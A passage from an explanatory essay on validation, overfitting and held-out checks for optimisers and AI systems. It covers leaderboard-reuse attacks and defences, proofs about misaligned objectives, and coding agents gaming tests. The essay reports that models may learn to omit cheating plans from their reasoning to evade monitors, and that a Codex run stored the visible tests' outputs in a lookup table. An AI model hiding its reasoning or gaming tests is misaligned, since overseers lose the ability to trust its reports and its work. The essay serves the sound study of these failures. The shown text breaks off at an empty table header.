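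That could change if the graders that set the reward also read the reasoning. A model that wrote down a plan to cheat would then lose reward, and it could avoid this by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. Leaving out the plan may well be the smaller change, like the slight adjustment that gets MacDermott's misaligned models past the test.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI gives early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines also recommend a live monitor that can alert someone on call and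 automatically pause a run.

A monitor that pauses a run is a check, and developers can use it as MacDermott recommends unless they keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

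Developers can also break the separation by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It examined whether this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis.

Even a perfect separation leaves some pressure on the reasoning, because training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to well-graded answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They regard this control as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become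 harder as models grow more intelligent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment.

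## Using the same set many times

Developers can overfit to a held-out set without ever training on it, because its results influence what they keep and what they try next. Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average they get 50 right, but the best of them will probably get about 66. On 100 new questions, that person should expect to get 50 right.

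Luck of this kind is fairly easy to allow for if all the candidates exist before anyone sees a score. Anyone who knows that 1,000 people took part can work out that luck alone would produce a top score of about 66. The effect also grows slowly, so even with a million people tossing coins, the best score would be only about 74.

### Learning from the scores

The damage is much greater when people use earlier scores to build later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions, where the organisers keep the correct labels secret and post each submission's score on a leaderboard. The attacker submits many random lists of labels and discards those that get less than half right. The final submission gives each item the label that most of the remaining lists give it.

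The same trick works on the coin-tossers. Those who scored above 50 got about 54 right on average, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote among roughly 500 such people amplifies this edge and gets about 96 of the 100 questions right, but it gets only about 50 right on a new set of 100. The attacker has used the scores to reconstruct most of the answer key and has learned nothing else.

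Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. They copied the rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions and at the time rounded scores only to the fifth decimal place. The final submission scored far better on the leaderboard than on the other 8,000 labels, where it was still right only about half the time. In this attack, the inflation of the leaderboard score grows with √(*k*/*n*), for *k* submissions and *n* leaderboard labels, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. To defend against such attacks, Kaggle limited how often people could submit and ranked the final entries on a separate, private set of labels.

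### A bound for pass-or-fail answers

An organiser can also reveal less, telling the developers only whether each candidate passed or failed. Suppose the held-out set is a random sample of *n* independent items from the cases of interest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) then bounds the damage from reuse by counting the answers the developers could have received.

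For a candidate that the developers chose before they saw any answers, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(score is wrong by more than *e*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ne*²),

where the score is the share of items the candidate gets right, and "wrong" means different from its true success rate. After *k* answers, there are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of passes and failures. If the answers are all that the developers know about the set, each sequence leads them to one next candidate, so they can reach at most 2^*k* candidates. The probability that the set misjudges any of these by more than *e* is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

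2^*k* × 2 exp(−2*ne*²).

Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *e* gives

*e* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / 2*n*).

With 1,000 items and no earlier answers, there is at least a 95% chance that the next candidate's score is wrong by no more than about 4 percentage points. That margin grows to about 9 points after 20 answers and 19 points after 100. To get back to 4 points after 20 answers, the developers would need about 4,800 items.

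The bound covers the worst case, in which developers exploit the answers as cleverly as possible. But it applies only to pass-or-fail answers, and developers usually see more. An exact score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal about as much as ten pass-or-fail answers. Developers who read the items a candidate got wrong may learn far more.

### Rationing the answers

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds small changes in the score. The organisers choose a margin and treat each submission as follows:

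1. They compute its score on the held-out set.
2. They compare this with the best score posted so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, they post it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise they post the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best posted score is 70. A submission that scores 73 gets back 70, while one that scores 76 gets back 75. The next submission then has to score above 80 to change the posted score. The majority-vote attack stops working because random lists soon fail to beat the best score, so the attacker can no longer tell which ones got more than half right. The posted score can rise only a limited number of times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of answers. The upper bound on the error therefore grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

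The drawback is that participants do not learn of real improvements smaller than the margin. To see how much this matters, Blum and Hardt used 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition to test a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. But that competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from the simulation.

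Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a way round the original Ladder. An attacker who already knows some of the labels can use them to raise the score of each new random list just past the margin, and so keep getting informative answers. Hardt proposes adding random noise to both the comparison and the posted score. In his simulations, a fairly small amount of noise mostly neutralised a majority-vote attack. The noise also improves the guarantee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a set 1,000 times larger cuts the guaranteed error by a factor of about 16, compared with 10 for the original Ladder.

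Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout takes a different approach and charges developers only when they overfit. Their program, Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the held-out set. The developers can ask it for any average, such as a candidate's accuracy, and it answers in these steps:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training figure. The developers learn only that the two roughly agree.
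3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of those questions reveal overfitting.

One experiment used pure noise. Each of 20,000 records had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Half the records were used for training and half were held out. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out half and about 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had used the held-out half to choose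 the attributes, though not to train in the ordinary sense.

When the analyst could consult the held-out half only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was a fair estimate. In another run, 20 of the attributes were slightly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used settings below those their proof requires, so the experiment is encouraging evidence for practical use but does not test the guarantee.

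A companion method, SparseValidate, answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out set and stops after a fixed number of failures. If at most two of 20 answers are failures, there are only 211 possible sequences of answers, compared with about a million without the limit. With 1,000 items, that reduces the bound from about 9 points to 7.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had tuned image classifiers for almost ten years. They followed the original collection procedures, but accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Repeated tuning was probably not the main cause, although the drops resemble the overfitting that the theory warns about. Later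 models had come out of more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have hurt them more, yet they kept most of their lead over earlier ones.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models' leads grew. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them widened from 26.4 points to 28.2.

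Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they instead chose the pictures that human labellers had most often matched to the right label, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. They cannot rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

There are two possible explanations for why years of reuse did so little visible damage. Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that researchers trained all these models in similar ways, so there were fewer real alternatives to choose from than there were evaluations. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations.

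Reuse did more to distort Chatbot Arena, a website that rates language models by asking people to vote for the better of two models' anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release.

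To see what luck alone could do, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but a company could have published the higher figure. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, which is a legitimate reason to choose the better version. (Their simulations also show gains from testing more versions, but they give conflicting sizes: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.)

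Private testing also gives companies more of the users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. Above all, they recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, so that readers can see how many attempts lay behind a winning result.

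The two cases are compatible. On ImageNet, sampling error was about 0.4 percentage points and the models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so luck could barely change the overall order. On Chatbot Arena, many models had ratings within each other's margins of error, and companies could hide their bad attempts.

### Rewriting a goal until its plan passes

Designers can overfit to a validation goal in the same way. Suppose the designers in Gillen's strawberry example learn that the gel failed because it had no cells, so they add a requirement about cells to the target goal and run the optimiser again. This gives the optimiser part of the validation goal, even though it never receives the goal itself. The next plan might print dead cells in the right positions, which would pass. But the validation goal's condition about cells no longer tests anything, because the optimiser was already working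 towards the right arrangement of cells.

Limiting the designers to pass-or-fail answers would slow this down, but it would also make failures less useful for repairing the target goal. A full report on Gillen's coffee example gives a pass or a failure for each of the nine conditions, so it has 512 possible values and counts as nine answers.

The bound gives designers no usable figure for the remaining risk, because hand-written requirements are not a random sample of independent items. Even if they were, three would be far too few, since with *n* = 3 and *d* = 0.05 the margin of error is 78 percentage points before anyone has seen a single answer. Choosing the held-back conditions at random from the designers' list would not help much, because that would only sample what the designers wrote down, not everything people want.

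A simpler method sets an upper limit on the risk by counting the possible answers. Suppose a flawed plan chosen in advance had a 1% chance of passing. Each pass-or-fail answer would at most double the chance that the designers end up with a flawed plan that passes. After seven answers, the upper limit would exceed 100% and be useless. Nobody has a good way to estimate that initial chance for a set of hand-written requirements, either.

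The reassuring results from ImageNet probably don't carry over either. Those researchers had thousands of test pictures and trained similar models that made similar mistakes. An optimiser that searches for any plan meeting the target goal may have much stranger plans available, and the designers have only a handful of conditions to catch them.

A reasonable compromise is to study each failure closely, accept that this uses up the conditions involved, and write new ones before the next run. Ideally, someone who hasn't worked on the target goal would write them and hide them from the designers until a plan fails. In the strawberry example, only two of the three original conditions would be unused after the gel. The designers could repeat this a few times at most before they needed new ideas about what they want from a strawberry.

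## What a pass cannot show when the set is incomplete

A fresh held-out set can still miss a fault if nothing in it tests for that fault. How serious this is depends on what the designers are checking. They might check an objective by comparing its scores with people's judgements on a sample of outcomes, which measures how often the objective is right. Or, as Gillen proposes, they might check whether a finished plan meets requirements that the optimiser never received. This tests the plan they are about to carry out, but only against requirements that somebody wrote down.

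### Errors too rare to sample

Suppose an objective misjudges 0.1% of outcomes, and the designers check it on outcomes drawn at random. Each check has a 99.9% chance of missing the error, so the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.999^*n*, which is 37% for 1,000 checks and 5% for 3,000. To reduce it to 1%, the designers need about 4,600 checks.

If a program passes 3,000 checks without an error, its designers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. That is excellent for many purposes. A program that reads postcodes and gets one in 1,000 wrong is useful, because people don't decide where to send letters based on which postcodes it misreads.

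An objective can score almost every plan correctly and still be wrong about the one an optimiser chooses, because the optimiser picks the plan with the highest score. If the objective scores 0.1% of plans wrongly, an optimiser that compares 10,000 plans will include about ten with wrong scores, and any that are scored too high by a large enough margin will rank at the top.

### How little disagreement a disaster needs

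Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how closely an objective must match human values before a check on it can rule out disaster. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states. A function *f* gives the value that humans place on each state, from 0 for the worst imaginable to 1 for the best, and a function *g* gives the agent's values on the same scale. The researchers in the model deploy the agent if

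P(*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ *β*,

where *x* is a state drawn at random, with every state equally likely. So *β* is the highest rate of disagreement that the check tolerates. The model is generous to the researchers, since it assumes that they know the rate is within this limit, whereas a real sample gives only an estimate.

Once deployed, the agent optimises the world for *g*. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if the expected human value of the result falls to that of the worst possible state as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. To count as catastrophic, *g* must have this effect whatever the method of optimisation and whichever states were likely at the start.

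Their first theorem covers a world in which humans consider no state perfect, so that *f* is always below 1, and do not value all states equally. Some catastrophic *g* can then pass the check if and only if

*β* ≥ 1 / (number of states).

The proof takes the human value function *f*, raises the value of its worst state to 1 and leaves the other values unchanged. The new function differs from *f* at only one state, but it gives that state the highest value. If *β* is any smaller, the check allows no difference from *f*, so only *f* can pass.

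The second theorem allows for perfect states. If humans assign at least three different values, a catastrophic *g* can pass if and only if

*β* ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

More disagreement is necessary here because raising the worst state to 1 would only tie it with the perfect states. A catastrophic function must also score every perfect state below 1.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

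| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right for three of the four settings, but optimisation can make the fourth, which leads to a crash, much more likely. One of the optimisers in the paper multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(*k* × *g*), where *k* is the optimising power, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the probability of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 70% when *k* is 10 and over 99% when *k* is 50.

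Four settings are easy to check, but a railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576, and a wrong value for even one of them may matter. If exactly one is wrong, inspectors who test settings at random, without repeats, must test 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The second theorem sounds more reassuring, but partly because its definition of "catastrophic" is strict. If a fifth of all states are perfect, a catastrophic function must disagree with humans about slightly more than a fifth of states, and a small sample would reveal that. Suppose instead that *g* gives the worst state a 1 and agrees with humans about every other state. An optimiser might settle on the worst state just as easily as on a perfect one, but *g* does not count as catastrophic because a perfect state is still a possible outcome.

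Cross and colleagues also consider a world whose states vary continuously. Here the check ignores differences smaller than a set tolerance and limits how often larger ones may occur. Some catastrophic function passes however strict these two limits are and whatever humans value. Cross and colleagues build one by adding a spike to the human value function at its lowest point, so thin that a random sample will hardly ever land on it.

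These theorems show that a disastrous function exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strong check to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each function that training might produce. They suggest giving simpler functions higher probabilities, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, so simplicity alone does not determine the probabilities.

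The continuous result also assumes that the sample is spread over many states. If there is a single worst state and the researchers always test it, no fully catastrophic function can pass, although nearly catastrophic ones can. This is a good reason to add known disasters to a held-out set by hand rather than rely on random sampling.

### Checking the plan against a list

If the agent at the junction has to submit its plan before acting, it will propose to turn both trains. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the trains will collide, without sampling a million settings, because the optimiser has already found the setting where its objective is wrong. Checking a plan is therefore far more efficient than checking an objective, provided that the reviewer thinks to ask about collisions.

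*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens to attributes of the world that people care about but designers leave out of the objective. In the model, people would always like more of every attribute, but the attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

Under these assumptions, an optimiser that improves the objective until it settles in a final state will leave every omitted attribute at its lowest value. If any were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would improve the objective further, so the state could not have been final.

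Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The figures in this table are invented to fit that set-up, and each attribute has a minimum of zero.

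| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. The total rises too at first, because the early trades are good, but it ends below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation eventually pushes the total below any given level, provided that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

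Suppose the designers of this system split their goal, giving the optimiser revenue and engagement and holding back a requirement that diversity stay above 3. The optimiser drives diversity to zero, so the plan fails validation. Well-being is also at zero. Nobody has measured it, but the designers can tell from the failure on diversity that their target goal leaves too much out. In this model all the omitted attributes fall together, so one held-out attribute can stand in for the rest. Validation goals can therefore sometimes expose a gap that none of their conditions describes.

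However, the warning may disappear once the designers act on it. If they add diversity to the target goal, the optimiser ends with revenue, engagement and diversity at about 5.8 each, and a check on diversity now passes even though well-being is still at zero. The check cannot detect the loss of an attribute that is missing from both halves of the goal, unless some other held-out condition happens to fall with it.

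Whether another condition falls along with the forgotten one depends on the resources they share. Diversity and well-being both fall because both compete with revenue for space on the same screen. In Gillen's coffee example, a machine could send private information out of the building without using much more water, gas or money. If the designers had forgotten the condition about information, those about water, gas and money would probably still have passed.

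One condition in Gillen's strawberry example partly avoids this difficulty. It requires the world outside the room to be just as it would have been if the machine had done nothing, which covers even attributes nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why such a condition would help. If the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute constant, and the objective correctly values the listed ones, then any gain on the objective is a real gain. But they admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Every plan changes something outside the room, even if only the air temperature, so the designers need another list to specify which changes count.

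### Disputes about omitted attributes

How bad the omission is remains a matter of dispute. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that the theorem about unlimited loss says what would happen if the omitted attributes could fall very low. They might not be able to. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them so that

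2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off despite losing all the beauty.

Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is such a limit, so Neth proposes a condition that allows for one. Suppose some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Then an optimiser that settles in a final state will leave people worse off than at the start. This condition is easier to apply to a real case because designers can ask whether they would accept the plan if some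 unlisted thing they cared about disappeared, although they still have to think of that thing.

An objective can also be wrong because it gives the attributes the wrong weights, even if it includes all of them. Neth noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not cover this case, and Cross and colleagues took it up. They consider the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, and prove that for any such state there is an objective that rises with every attribute and still leads the optimiser there. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its weights lead it to give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

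The damage depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Suppose people value two attributes as 2*a* + *b*, while the agent's objective is *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* are at least zero and add up to at most 10, the agent puts everything into *b*, and people get a value of 10 when they could have had 20. If instead the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 100, the agent chooses some of each, and people get 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

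A check on the finished plan suits this fault well, because setting a minimum for each attribute requires much less knowledge than giving the exact weights. The restaurant's owner may be unable to say how many extra meals would make up for one unhappy customer, but can still hold back a minimum level of satisfaction for the check, and the worst plans will fail it.

The floors help only with attributes that somebody can measure. Machine learning already uses the technique of requiring systems to do well on a whole set of proxies, and Neth likewise points out that even a set can miss features that matter if nobody can measure them.

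### Equal scores and different models

The theorems describe what could happen under unlimited optimisation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a milder problem in ordinary training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers then cannot tell from the score which of these models they have.

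One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: the daily rate *b* at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days *D* that person stays infectious. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate *b* − 1/*D*. Suppose the measured growth rate is 0.3 a day. A rate of 0.8 with 2 infectious days fits, because 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. So does a rate of 0.35 with 20 infectious days, because 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3.

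Under the first pair of values, about 8% of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 58%. Holding back some of the early days for validation would not help, since both versions predict them equally well. No amount of early data would separate the two versions, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

In a larger experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a training program makes. The researchers then tested them on the usual validation pictures, on distorted versions of those pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

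| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Underspecification appears in the last column, not in the low averages, which show that most of these pictures are much harder. The models scored almost the same on the usual set, but on pixelated pictures the spread between their scores was more than 20 times as wide. A developer who chose one of the 50 by its validation score would have been choosing its resistance to pixelation more or less at random.

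A model's score on the usual set also did little to predict its scores on the distorted pictures, and its score on one distortion did little to predict its score on another, though with 50 models a moderate correlation could have been missed. A model that handles pixelation well may therefore handle blur badly. So one held-out attribute does not always give warning about the others, as it did for the content recommender.

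D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In two versions, the relation between predicted risk and actual disease was nearly the same for each of four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was not the whole explanation.

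The differences in these stress tests, which were meant to resemble deployment, were mostly a few percentage points, far from catastrophic. But nothing in the experiments was searching for gaps in the validation set, so the behaviour that the set left undetermined varied by chance. If an optimiser has a reason to prefer one of the equally scoring candidates, the result may well be worse than a random choice among them.

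D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test explicitly for every behaviour that an application requires and that the standard held-out score does not guarantee. This is sensible advice, and a hospital that owns a new type of camera should test the model on images from it. But developers still have to list the required behaviours, and the tests will not cover any they leave out.

### Limiting the search as well

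If the list will always be incomplete, designers can also reduce the optimisation pressure, so that the system is less likely to reach whatever the list has missed. Cross and colleagues draw this conclusion from their theorems and suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, a machine that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

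*When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as a system that starts from a base distribution of actions, ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than simply taking the highest-scoring action. For example, if the base distribution is the trading plans that people ordinarily come up with and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer picks a random plan from the best-scoring 1% of these.

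A quantilizer limits the chance of choosing a harmful plan even when nobody knows what the objective has left out. It samples from the top fraction *q* of ordinary plans, as ranked by the objective, so each plan becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, or 100 times when *q* is 1%. Suppose one in a million ordinary trading plans would crash the market. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% would pick such a plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if the objective ranked all the market-crashing plans at the top, in which case a maximiser would be certain to pick one.

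A held-out check can reduce the risk further. If it catches 90% of the plans that would cause a crash, the probability that the quantilizer proposes such a plan and the check misses it is at most one in 100,000. The same check offers much less protection against a maximiser, which may always produce the kind of plan the check misses.

Accepting the first candidate that is good enough works in nearly the same way. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 was worthless but scored 100, the top fifth of candidates scored 8 or more. Stopping at the first of these was in effect quantilizing with *q* at 20%, so the risk of ending up with a worthless candidate was about 0.5%, five times the rate among all candidates. With *q* at 1%, the risk would be 10%.

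The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* relies on the idea that a teacher who forgets to penalise some failures should still remember to penalise their own common mistakes. Suppose 5% of ordinary trading plans depend on inside information, and the objective does not penalise this. If those plans also earn the most, a quantilizer with *q* at 5% will choose one every time. The risks also add up over many decisions. A one-in-10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 independent decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

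People can also limit optimisation by watching the results and stopping in time. Neth suggests pursuing the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This is the early stopping that Sohl-Dickstein recommends, but it relies on people's overall sense of how things are going instead of a validation set, so nobody has to measure every attribute. In the content recommender's case, someone who noticed that the total was no longer rising would stop near 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go further and let people replace the objective at regular intervals. They prove that a system can keep improving matters this way, but only if it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. Neither approach helps when a plan does its damage in a single step.

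Quantilizers have a different limitation, which matters most for the tasks Gillen had in mind. They can only choose plans from the base distribution, and few of the plans people ordinarily come up with would copy a strawberry cell by cell. If one in a billion of those plans would work, *q* has to be around one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of success. The guarantee then allows harmful plans to become a billion times as likely as they were under the base distribution, so it offers no real protection.

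## Hidden tests for coding agents

Software provides the most direct evidence on held-out checks, because researchers can let a coding agent work against one set of tests and then run another set it has never seen. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It typically writes code, runs the visible tests, reads the failures and tries again. The visible tests correspond to Gillen's target goal, and the hidden tests to his validation goal.

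Programs passed tests in useless ways long before language models wrote them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes how GenProg, an early program-repair system, had to sort a list. The test checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg passed it by returning an empty list. Researchers in the field use the term "overfitting patch" for a fix that passes the tests but is wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to the early work on automatic repair.

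Many agents write their own visible tests. Given a bug report, the agent writes a test that reproduces the bug and then changes the code until the test passes. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted how often the changed code passed the agent's own test but failed the hidden ones. This happened in 17–26% of patched tasks for SWE-agent, which decides its own steps, and in 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure.

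Revising a patch against such a test does not help much. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes an experiment with 220 patches that had failed a generated test. A language model revised them, and 22 then passed, but 14 of those 22 failed the hidden tests. Hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether it had passed left the failure rate high, and slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests. (A generated test can itself be wrong, in which case satisfying it may spoil a good patch.)

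### Features that work alone and fail together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 programming tasks that were much larger than a bug fix. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task the agent received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. The researchers kept back an average of 93 hidden tests. (They call the visible ones "validation tests", although the agents optimise against them.)

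Each visible test exercises one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group the results. A hidden test combines several features in a single query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues then measure

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed,

which they call the reward hacking gap.

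The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which was run with several other models. In most settings they scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points.

The gap tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (their abstract gives 28). The largest gap they report is 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on any single task. They attribute the trend to interactions between features, which increase faster than the number of features. For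 example, 10 features make 45 pairs, while 100 features make 4,950.

They also compared three ways of organising an agent's search. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the most promising version. Linear repeatedly revises a single version, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. None of them closed the gap. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches did not reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The researchers' company, Weco AI, develops AIDE, so they have an interest in this comparison, but the results do not consistently favour AIDE.

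The most blatant case of gaming was an AIDE run in which Codex had to write a C compiler. One early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up answers in a 2,900-line table instead of compiling anything. The agent had filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it because its visible score was higher.

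Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped results did not recognise columns from a joined table.

### Hiding a random share of the tests

Gabor and colleagues hid tests in a simpler way. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents did not know about the hidden tests. They had ten minutes per problem and could read and edit the files that contained the visible tests.

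Gabor and colleagues ran hidden tests on only three agents, all using 2025 models: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they revised the study in May 2026, they added newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but used GPT-5 to read and judge those models' code instead of running hidden tests on it.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests. The three agents made 435 attempts on the other 145, and 276 of these attempts passed all the visible tests. The table classifies 270 of those 276, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

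| What the program did | Passed all hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
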